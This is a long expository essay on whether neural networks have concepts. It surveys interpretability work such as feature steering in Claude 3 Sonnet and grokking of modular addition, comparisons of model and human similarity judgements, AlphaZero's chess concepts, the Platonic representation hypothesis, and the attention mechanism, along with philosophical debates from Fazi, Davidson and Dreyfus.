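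A feature for famous landmarks in general would have passed that test too. The researchers therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations for how well the text matched the description "Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest activations were essentially all on references to that bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other San Francisco sights. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature responds when a text mentions the bridge.

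Neither test shows that the model uses the feature. For that, researchers rely on intervention, which means changing an internal state on purpose to see whether the output changes as expected. To force feature i to a chosen strength c, they can replace the state x with

x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

and let the remaining layers run as usual. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value. Asked about its physical form, the unaltered model answered that it had none. The altered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its towers and cables. Anthropic let the public try a version of this model, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how its replies kept turning to the bridge.

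This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because no ordinary text would push it to ten times its normal maximum.

Another feature responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, and to other programming errors such as division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the feature to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. Before this change, the model seems to have relied on the feature to take the error into account.

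### Whether features are the network's own units

Later work has found more features that respond to the same concept in very different inputs. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study in which Tarng and colleagues examined a feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in a typed smiley, and lines of code that draw eyes on a screen.

But the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on choices researchers make. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the list of 1 million features included one for popular tourist attractions, which responded to both the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, while the list of 34 million included a feature for the bridge itself. A longer list may split one feature into several. A general feature may also fail to respond in cases that a more specific one covers, so a "bridge" feature might not respond to the Golden Gate Bridge. Patrick Leask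 and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could break an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which makes it hard to treat any one list as the model's basic features.

The same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as high on an automatic measure of interpretability as those from trained models. So a feature that people can name may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. This objection does not apply to the intervention on the programming feature, because the evidence there was a change in the model's predictions.

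There is a strong case that Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal direction that tracked the Golden Gate Bridge and influenced its output. The case that its 34 million directions are an inventory of its concepts is much weaker. Templeton and colleagues say that their set is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether features match the model's computations.

### Similarity judgements from people and models

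Researchers tend to pick out features that they recognise, which makes models look more human than they may be. Comparing how people and models judge the same items reduces this problem. In a common task, participants see three objects and choose the odd one out. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. The study used 1,854 objects, and the human data set has since grown to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

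Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements from models instead. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. From each set of judgements, Du and colleagues calculated 66 numbers for every object, chosen to predict which object was the odd one out. Many of these dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Objects clustered much as they do in human judgements, and the numbers also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. The researchers concluded that the models' representations had fundamental similarities to human ones but were not identical.

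People often disagree on this task. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from how often people agree that no model could predict individual human choices more than about 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The language model LLaMA3-70B scored below that ceiling, and its representations differed from human ones particularly on visual properties.

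The differences are clearer when models and people are asked about the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales were general, such as how exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience a thing, such as a flower, through a sense like smell or through moving a part of the body like the torso. The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as another person's did. In 16 of the 28 combinations of model and general scale, they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar. The same was true of only 4 of 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

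Models also trained on images matched human ratings more closely on visual scales. This fits the idea that the missing knowledge comes from perception, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides training on images.

### Whether models compress categories more tightly

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with data from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item is. An algorithm then grouped the items using the internal vectors that each of more than 40 models assigns to them. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups, the models' groups scored about 0.55 against the human categories, using each model's best layer. The large version of BERT, an early language model, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models up to a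 hundred times its size.

The models did worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model that organizes the category the same way should place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and the human ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. These measurements mainly used the vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has processed the word. The correlations were even lower in the layers that sorted items best into categories.

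Shani and colleagues also scored each set of groups by

L = I(X;C) + β × D.

Here I(X;C) is the number of bits an item's group provides about the item's identity, D is the average squared distance between an item and its group's centre, and β sets the balance between them. A low score means compact groups that take few bits to describe. Human categories scored worse than the models' groups for every number of groups tested. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories because they are more useful for flexible reasoning.

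Part of this gap may come from the measurement. The algorithm that formed the models' groups, k-means, works by reducing squared distances, and D is the average of those same distances. The distances also come from the model's own vectors. If a model places "whale" near "shark", people who class whales as mammals get a worse score, even though their category better explains why whales breathe air. Human categories would probably score worse than the model's groups even if the model's similarity judgements were close to human ones. The weak match on typicality, which does not depend on this score, is stronger evidence of a difference. The study could not include models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal vectors are not public.

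Distance may also be the wrong way to measure how similar things seem to people. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 finding that human similarity judgements depend on context and are not symmetrical. For example, people may judge a less familiar country to be more similar to a famous one than the reverse, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Other psychologists found that distances can predict human judgements well if the weight of each dimension changes with context. A model may therefore have the relevant information even if one fixed set of distances matches human judgements poorly.

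Agreement between models and people can be superficial. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of individual sentences matched people's fairly well. But when the researchers compared which sentences received similar patterns of ratings, the models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

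### Abstraction without innate concepts

The comparison with people is also relevant to an old dispute about where concepts come from. Empiricists think people build nearly all their concepts from experience, using a few general-purpose mechanisms. Nativists think many concepts are innate, or that the mind starts with systems specialised for particular subjects. Empiricists have long struggled to explain how anyone forms a general idea of a triangle from particular ones, since the idea has to cover triangles of every shape.

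The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Empiricism Without Magic* (2018) that image-recognition networks supply the missing mechanism, which he calls transformational abstraction. Layer by layer, they convert a picture into a form that depends less on irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or the angle of view. A simple version subtracts each pixel's brightness from the next pixel's and keeps the largest result. For a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, the differences are 0, 9, 0, 0, and the largest is 9. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 9, 9 and the differences become 0, 0, 9, 0, but the largest is still 9, so the network registers the edge in either position. Later layers can repeat the process with combinations of edges, and eventually with shapes such as triangles.

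Engineers built in the rule that the network looks for the same pattern everywhere in the picture. Buckner can accept this, because the rule contains nothing about triangles or cats, and empiricists have always allowed general-purpose mechanisms. His case is stronger for networks that learn from unlabeled pictures than for language models, whose training text already contains human concepts.

Nativists can reply that the mechanism needs far too much experience. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text GPT-3 trained on. The comparison isn't exact, because people also have years of sight and touch to draw on when they learn a word, but children still learn from much less language.

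Another reply is that tolerance to variation explains how a network groups things, but not what makes concepts usable in reasoning. If a network represented "dog bites man" by adding up its features for dog, man and biting, it would get the same total for "man bites dog", because addition ignores order. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a general version of this objection in 1988, arguing that thought requires structured symbols. Language models partly avoid this problem because they keep a separate state for each token, along with information about its position. This lets them store who bit whom, but it does not show that their features support inferences.

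One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to represent the concept of addition. Templeton and colleagues found that it responded to an invented function name, "bar", when a program defined "bar" as adding two numbers. It also responded when "bar" called another function that did the adding, but not when that other function multiplied. The model had connected a new name with addition after a single definition, even through an intermediate step. When the researchers forced the feature to five times its maximum activation while the model processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output the answer 3 and an explanation that the function returns a sum.

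So at least one feature can combine with new information and change a conclusion. But programming has exact rules, and a program explicitly defines what each function does. The dog that looks like a raccoon would be a harder test. A similar experiment would have to change the network's representation of the animal's parentage without changing its representation of the animal's appearance, and show that the network's answer matched the parentage.

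## Whether machine concepts must match human ones

A network can organise a subject very differently from people and still get every answer right. The best-understood example is a small network that learned to add using a method that isn't taught in schools. Researchers have worked out nearly every step of that method.

### Addition by rotation

Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is an example of addition modulo 12. Seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the network design behind current language models, to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

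The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this kind of late improvement "grokking".

A clock face shows what the network had learned. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The two rotations add up to 480°, which is a full turn and another 120°, and 120° is the position of 4. The network does the same with 113 positions instead of 12. It stores each rotation as a sine and a cosine, and combines two rotations with formulas from school trigonometry:

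cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 270° and 210°, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and −0.5. The formulas give −0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120°.

The network then turns the angle into an answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains this step as trying each possible answer and rotating back by that amount. The right answer leaves an angle of zero, whose cosine is 1, the highest possible score. But 113 positions on a circle are only about 3.2° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about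 −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by altering the network. It did no better than guessing when they removed the five rotation speeds, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others. When they replaced the network's outputs with the ones their formula predicts, the error on unseen sums fell to about a fifth of what it had been. The rotations had developed gradually while the network still seemed only to be memorising, and its score on new sums jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

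This is about as clear a case of Freeborn's systematic understanding as anyone has found. The network adds perfectly, but it has no way to learn that 57 is the number after 56, which every child who can add knows. If you double every number modulo 113, every sum in the table remains correct, so nothing in the training data distinguishes a step of one from a step of two.

However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training settings can lead a network to a different mechanism. One simpler network design uses every available rotation speed, which would be 56 for sums modulo 113, whereas transformers use far fewer. The paper proposes that these solutions are versions of a single, more abstract method.

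Multiplication seemed messier. Networks learned it too, but they appeared to use all the rotation speeds at once, which researchers took to mean that the method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. The remedy is to order the numbers as successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and then they repeat. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 is indeed 5 modulo 7. When the numbers are arranged around a circle in this order, multiplication becomes rotation too. Analysed this way, the networks turned out to use only a few speeds, so their method had looked uninterpretable because of how people described it.

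### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero may have given chess players new ideas, whereas the addition network used rotations, which mathematicians already knew about. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Nanda and colleagues mention a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found that AlphaZero still picks up many human chess concepts early in its training and then reinvents human opening theory.

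Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal values. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game, so the researchers could compare lines of play it preferred with lines it rejected from the same position. They searched for directions along which the preferred lines consistently scored higher.

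Many directions found this way could be useless or already familiar to players, so the researchers applied two filters. To test for novelty, they compared the network's internal states when it processed its own games with its states when it processed human games. They kept a direction only if the states from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. To test whether a direction could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the direction if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same type.

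Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom has held a world title. They first tried to solve puzzles built around the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. They were given no names or definitions for the concepts, but all four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

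In the version published two years later, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and small. It had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A player could also have formed a different idea from AlphaZero's that leads to the same moves. The result is still decent evidence that a machine can develop useful ideas without human examples, and that experts who lack those ideas can learn at least some of them.

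### Image cues that people do not see

Image-recognition networks sometimes respond to details that people cannot see. In a well-known example from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda that a network had classified correctly. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, still looks like the same panda to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon, and with more confidence than before. A natural interpretation is that the network had not learned much about what a panda is.

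Andrew Ilyas and colleagues complicated that conclusion with a 2019 experiment. Boge and de Regt explain its two key terms in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*. A feature of a picture is useful if it tends to go with the right label, and robust if it stays useful when someone changes the picture slightly. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which none of the useful features were robust. In one version, they altered a picture of, say, a dog until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". The alterations were too small to notice, so a person looking through the training set would have thought most of the labels were wrong.

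A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified well over half of the ordinary, unaltered pictures in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10% right. It could only have learned this from the invisible alterations, so the same faint patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, where they help predict the label.

Cameron Buckner asked in a 2020 article whether such patterns are worth investigating scientifically or are just artefacts of how networks process pictures. Even an artefact can be a good predictor. For example, pale discs of lens flare in a photograph are an excellent sign that the camera was pointing towards the sun, though there were no discs in the sky. If the invisible patterns come from something like the texture of fur, networks are detecting a feature of cats that people overlook. If they come from the way cameras and software store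 pictures, they will stop being good predictors when the equipment changes. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the originals.

It is also hard to find out which unfamiliar patterns a network uses. Boge and de Regt describe a 2018 experiment by Chang and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish simulated signs of a new particle from other activity in a detector. To help make this distinction, physicists use a quantity called invariant mass, which they calculate from the measured energies and momenta. The researchers never gave the network the mass, but it began to fail when they adjusted the data so that the mass no longer separated the two groups. The network had apparently been working out something equivalent.

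The adjustment barely affected the graphs of the other quantities. A physicist without the concept of invariant mass might not have noticed that anything was missing from the data. Physicists would be in the same position with a network that relied on a quantity nobody has thought of yet.

### Fazi's case for incommensurability

The media theorist Beatrice Fazi sees unfamiliar patterns as the normal case. She thinks a network's ways of abstracting are incommensurable with human ones, meaning that no common standard can measure both. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied this term from Greek mathematics to scientific theories in 1962, arguing that scientists on either side of a revolution may divide up the world so differently that the terms of one theory have no equivalents in the other.

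Fazi argues that people can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common. A person and a network have none, because a network does not live in the world or perceive it as people do. Its abstractions, she concludes, therefore have no human equivalents. Some engineers, including those in a research programme funded by the US military agency DARPA, try to make networks produce explanations in human terms. Fazi warns that this work assumes the networks' abstractions have human versions, which may never have existed.

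She does not think this rules out all comparison, though she expects it to be incomplete. She also adopts Kuhn's distinction between translating a term, which requires an equivalent in one's own language, and interpreting it, which only requires making it intelligible.

The standard objection comes from Donald Davidson, who criticised Kuhn and Feyerabend in 1974. Suppose explorers meet strangers who make complicated sounds. To establish that the sounds are a language, the explorers have to work out what some of them mean, which requires assuming that the strangers are mostly talking sense about things around them. If the explorers can't match any sound with a meaning, they have no grounds for thinking that the strangers have a different conceptual scheme rather than no language at all. So nobody could recognise a completely untranslatable scheme as a scheme. People can describe differences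 between two schemes, but only against a background that the schemes share.

Shane Denson, another media theorist, has applied this objection to Fazi's later claim that a language model builds an internal world of its own. When a chatbot cites a book that does not exist, people say that it has hallucinated. Denson points out that this makes sense only if the chatbot's output is about our world, since output that belonged to a separate world could not be wrong about ours.

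In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi answers that the error exists only for the human reader. The model has produced a likely continuation that is consistent with its own representations, and inventing a book is not a malfunction by that standard. People and models exchange text without necessarily exchanging meanings. She compares this to a visit from aliens, who would approach us from their own world even while both sides tried to build a shared one. She also thinks Davidson misrepresented his opponents. Kuhn came to describe incommensurability as local, affecting particular groups of related terms, and Feyerabend believed people could overcome translation difficulties through practice and immersion.

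This defence concedes a lot. Davidson argued against total untranslatability, so he could accept local incommensurability that people can overcome with practice. But if the incommensurability is local, Fazi cannot infer it from general differences between people and machines. She has to show, for each group of concepts, that people cannot come to understand them. Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be beyond people in this way until somebody tried another ordering of the numbers.

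The chess study counts against the strong version of Fazi's view. AlphaZero has no body and has never read a chess book, yet four chess players learned something from its internal states. The rules of chess and the aim of winning provided enough common ground without a shared experience of life. But the way the players learned fits her distinction between translation and interpretation fairly well. The researchers had no equivalent human term to offer, so the players worked from examples, much as someone learns a language by living among its speakers.

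The study is also consistent with Davidson's claim, since the new ideas were recognisable as chess ideas only because so much else was familiar. But it did not test that claim. The researchers discarded any concept they could not teach to another program, so a completely alien concept would never have reached the grandmasters. We therefore cannot say what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

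Davidson's argument also applies less directly to machines than to strangers, because people can recognise that a system is good at something without translating anything. AlphaZero's skill is obvious from its results, and so would be the skill of the network that Hooker and Hooker imagined, whose account of gravity nobody can interpret. It would still be uncertain whether the internal states behind the skill deserve to be called concepts.

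### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Fazi expects machines to diverge from human concepts, but some machine learning researchers expect networks to become more alike as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) conjecture that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality, meaning a model of how likely events in the world are to occur together. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a cat and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same animal, and a network that learns enough from either should end up representing the animal itself. Larger networks and more varied data and tasks should speed up the convergence, because fewer representations can serve many purposes at once.

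To test this, researchers need to compare networks whose internal numbers don't correspond to each other. One network may represent a picture with 700 numbers, while another represents its caption with 4,000. Researchers can still check whether both networks place the same items close together. This small example, with invented figures, gives each of five items a position on a line.

| Item | Position in the picture network | Nearest neighbour | Position in the text network | Nearest neighbour |
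|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog | 0 | dog |
| dog | 2 | wolf | 1 | cat |
| wolf | 3 | dog | 5 | dog |
| car | 10 | bus | 20 | bus |
| bus | 11 | car | 22 | car |

Every item except the dog has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so their score is 4/5, or 0.8. With k neighbours and n items, two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here. The distances match less well than the neighbours. The dog is as far from the wolf as the car is from the bus in the picture network, but twice as far in the text network.

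Huh and colleagues compared language models with picture networks on 1,024 captioned pictures, measuring the share of each picture's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. More capable language models matched the picture networks more closely, and the best scores were around 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. That is far above chance but far from a single shared representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise.

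### What survived a closer check

Comparisons can make large networks look more alike than they are, for two reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of internal values per item. Large networks have more of these values. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers across the two networks and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck.

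Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired the pictures with the wrong captions, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times over. This shows what score to expect when there is no real relationship. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed and s is the real score, then the corrected score is

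(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A real score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

They then repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of image networks and language models, and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability. For linear CKA, a measure that uses all the similarities between items at once, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The trend also disappeared for other measures of overall structure, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Video networks gave similar results.

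Better networks therefore seem to be more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since networks with the same overall structure would also share neighbours. But most of the evidence for the stronger, Platonic claim no longer holds up. It may never have been very strong, because, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Huh and colleagues themselves reported only a very weak trend for CKA.

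Bangachev and colleagues also explain how networks could share neighbours without sharing distances. They assume that a network represents each thing as a sum of directions for a few attributes. A cat might be furry, four-legged and a pet. A dog shares these attributes and a bus has none of them, so dogs end up near cats in any network that has learned the attributes. But one network may give "pet" more weight than another, which changes the distances but still leaves the dog closer to the cat than the bus is. The researchers also found that networks agree more about common words than rare ones. This suggests that some of the disagreement is noise from too few examples, which more training data would reduce.

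### Whether the agreement comes from the world

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between two models does not settle what either represents, so even perfect agreement between networks would leave a gap in the Platonic argument. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs in response to dogs and occasionally to a horse in bad light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses and never be mistaken. A second network that responds in the same way doesn't help decide between these interpretations, because it will respond to the same horses.

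Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues as a sign that this worry has practical consequences. The connection is looser than they suggest, because shuffling removes similarity that arises by chance, and Fodor's problem would remain even if none of the similarity were due to chance. They are more convincing when they say the evidence fits a weaker conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To go further, they want researchers to study what each internal state does for the system that uses it.

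A more ordinary explanation for the agreement is that the training data already contain human concepts. This includes photographs as well as text, because people photograph things they have words for, center them in the frame and often add captions. Some of the image networks that Gröger and colleagues tested had learned from category labels or captions, which supplied human concepts directly. Others had learned from photographs alone, but people had taken those photographs too. Two networks could both group cats with dogs because the animals are alike, or because people treat them as similar and the data reflect it.

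*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* rejects the Platonic conclusion partly because all the data come from people living under human conditions on Earth. It does not deny that the agreement is real. In one experiment it describes, Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to words without any paired examples. They used only the distances among the pictures and the distances among the words, and looked for the matching that made the two sets of distances fit best. With ten categories, they sometimes matched all ten correctly. A classifier built on the same principle got 51.1% right on a standard ten-category test, compared with 10% for guessing.

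Other studies make it unlikely that human language explains all of the agreement. Cichy and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at 92 pictures of objects, and compared it with recordings from macaques shown the same pictures. To some extent, the two species treated the same pictures as similar, although macaques have no words for them. Kumar and colleagues found that people tend to describe the smells of chemically similar molecules in similar terms, so human categories for smell partly follow the chemistry. Some networks have also learned similar methods without any human text or photographs. The addition networks trained only on tables of sums, and many of them learned to use rotations because the sums have that structure.

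This evidence does not show how much of the agreement between language models and picture networks comes from the world and how much comes from the people who described and photographed it. Comparisons with macaques do not settle the question, because macaques have eyes much like ours and live among many of the same kinds of objects. A better test would compare networks trained on recordings that nobody had framed or labelled, such as bat calls or radio signals from space, although people would still have built the receivers and decided where to point them.

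## How context enters a model and what stays outside

Many comparisons between networks give each word or picture one fixed position, but an item's meaning often depends on where it occurs. Suppose a walker receives the message "the bank is closed". If the earlier messages were about flooding, the walker can tell from the surrounding words that the sender means a riverbank. Without those messages, the walker might still work this out from the situation, knowing that the sender is standing beside a river. The news only matters if the walker was planning to go there, so its relevance depends on a purpose. Language models are very good at using surrounding words. They have less direct access to situations and purposes, and the more serious objections concern those.

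### How attention works

A language model starts with the same list of numbers for "bank" wherever the word occurs. Beckmann and Queloz explain how nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" then shift the list towards the riverbank meaning. Researchers call the mechanism attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer around this formula:

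Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network multiplies each token's current numbers by three grids of learned weights to produce three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a file, and a value like the file's contents. The tables Q, K and V hold these lists, with one row per token. QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens, which the network calculates by multiplying the entries of one token's query by the matching entries of the other token's key and adding the products. It divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for that query, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

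In this example, a model processes the phrase "the muddy bank" using queries of four numbers, so √d = 2. If the query for "bank" and the key for "muddy" are both (2, 1, 0, 1), their score is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. The table uses invented numbers to show how the model updates "bank" with information from the whole phrase. The first number in each value stands for the river meaning and the second for the lender.

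| Word | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |
| muddy | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.844 | (2, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.114 | (1, 1) |

The weighted average is (1.80, 0.11), and the network adds this to the starting numbers for "bank". If those were (1, 1), evenly balanced between the two meanings, they become (2.80, 1.11). In "the savings bank", "savings" could have the same key as "muddy" but the value (0, 2), and "bank" would end up at (1.11, 2.80).

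Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a score has a variance of d, so its typical size is √d. Vaswani and colleagues used queries of 64 numbers, which makes the typical size about 8. They suspected that without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token and leave slopes too small for effective training. Even in the small example, skipping the division would raise the weight on "muddy" from 0.844 to 0.980.

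Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel (eight in the original design), each with its own weights. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that in the phrase "a scared, winged creature", one calculation might pass information from the adjectives to "creature", which makes "shriek" a more likely next word than "debate".

Attention connects any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are. Earlier networks that read one token at a time had to carry information through every token in between, which made distant connections harder to learn. With attention, however, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of token pairs to score. A weighted average also ignores word order, so the network needs each token's position, which designers add at the start.

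Models that predict the next token also have to process each token without using the tokens after it, since those would reveal the answer during training. The network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In "the bank was muddy", the numbers for "bank" therefore cannot depend on "muddy", but the numbers for "muddy" and every later word can reflect both.

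Attention is a good answer to the complaint that a word turned into numbers loses its connection to the words around it. But attention can only draw on what is in the input. Software can add part of the situation, such as the date or a picture from a camera, if somebody has arranged to record it. In the pneumonia data, for example, nobody had recorded treatment.

### Dreyfus's argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued decades earlier that more information about the context would not be enough. He was criticising programs that reasoned with facts and rules, which most AI researchers then saw as the way to build an intelligent machine. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart in 1988, traces this approach to an old philosophical assumption that understanding any subject means having a theory of it, built from elements that mean the same in every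 context.

The later Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected that assumption. He argued that dividing an everyday situation into facts and rules only makes sense in some context and for some purpose, so the facts and rules already reflect that purpose. Martin Heidegger similarly argued that someone who uses a hammer exercises a skill within a background of other equipment, projects and social roles. People grow up into this background and don't need to store it as a set of facts. If that is right, a programmer who tries to write the background down will keep needing more background to say what each fact means.

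Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the history of AI supported their view. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could follow typed commands about a simplified world of blocks. Researchers hoped to make such miniature worlds more realistic and combine them, but their efforts did not lead to an understanding of everyday life. In 1973 Marvin Minsky proposed storing a "frame" for each typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, with default assumptions and slots for the details. Frames did not solve the problem either. Winograd lost faith in the approach and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

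The brothers suggested that common sense might be know-how rather than knowledge of facts. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn to recognise and respond to typical cases without acquiring a theory of how liquids behave. The failures they describe show that common sense is hard to write down, but don't prove it impossible.

### The frame problem

AI researchers call a precise version of part of this difficulty the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. Painting an object a certain colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it there. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A program using only these rules can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule specifies that moving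 an object leaves its colour unchanged.

Programmers can add a rule for each property that an action does not change, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N rules, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. It would be much simpler to assume that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express that assumption, because it never lets new information cancel an earlier conclusion. But learning that someone moved the object into a pot of paint should cancel the conclusion that it kept its colour. Researchers developed other logics that allow this, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

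Philosophers were interested in how a robot could tell which facts are relevant to what it is doing. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the cup and any spoon in it move, but the room temperature does not change. A robot with an enormous store of facts cannot check all of them after every movement, so it should check only the relevant ones. But relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now clear.

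Engineers could write rules for which facts matter in which context. A robot would then have to recognise the context from some of its features, and it would need a wider context to tell which features to use. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that there is no predetermined limit on what might be relevant.

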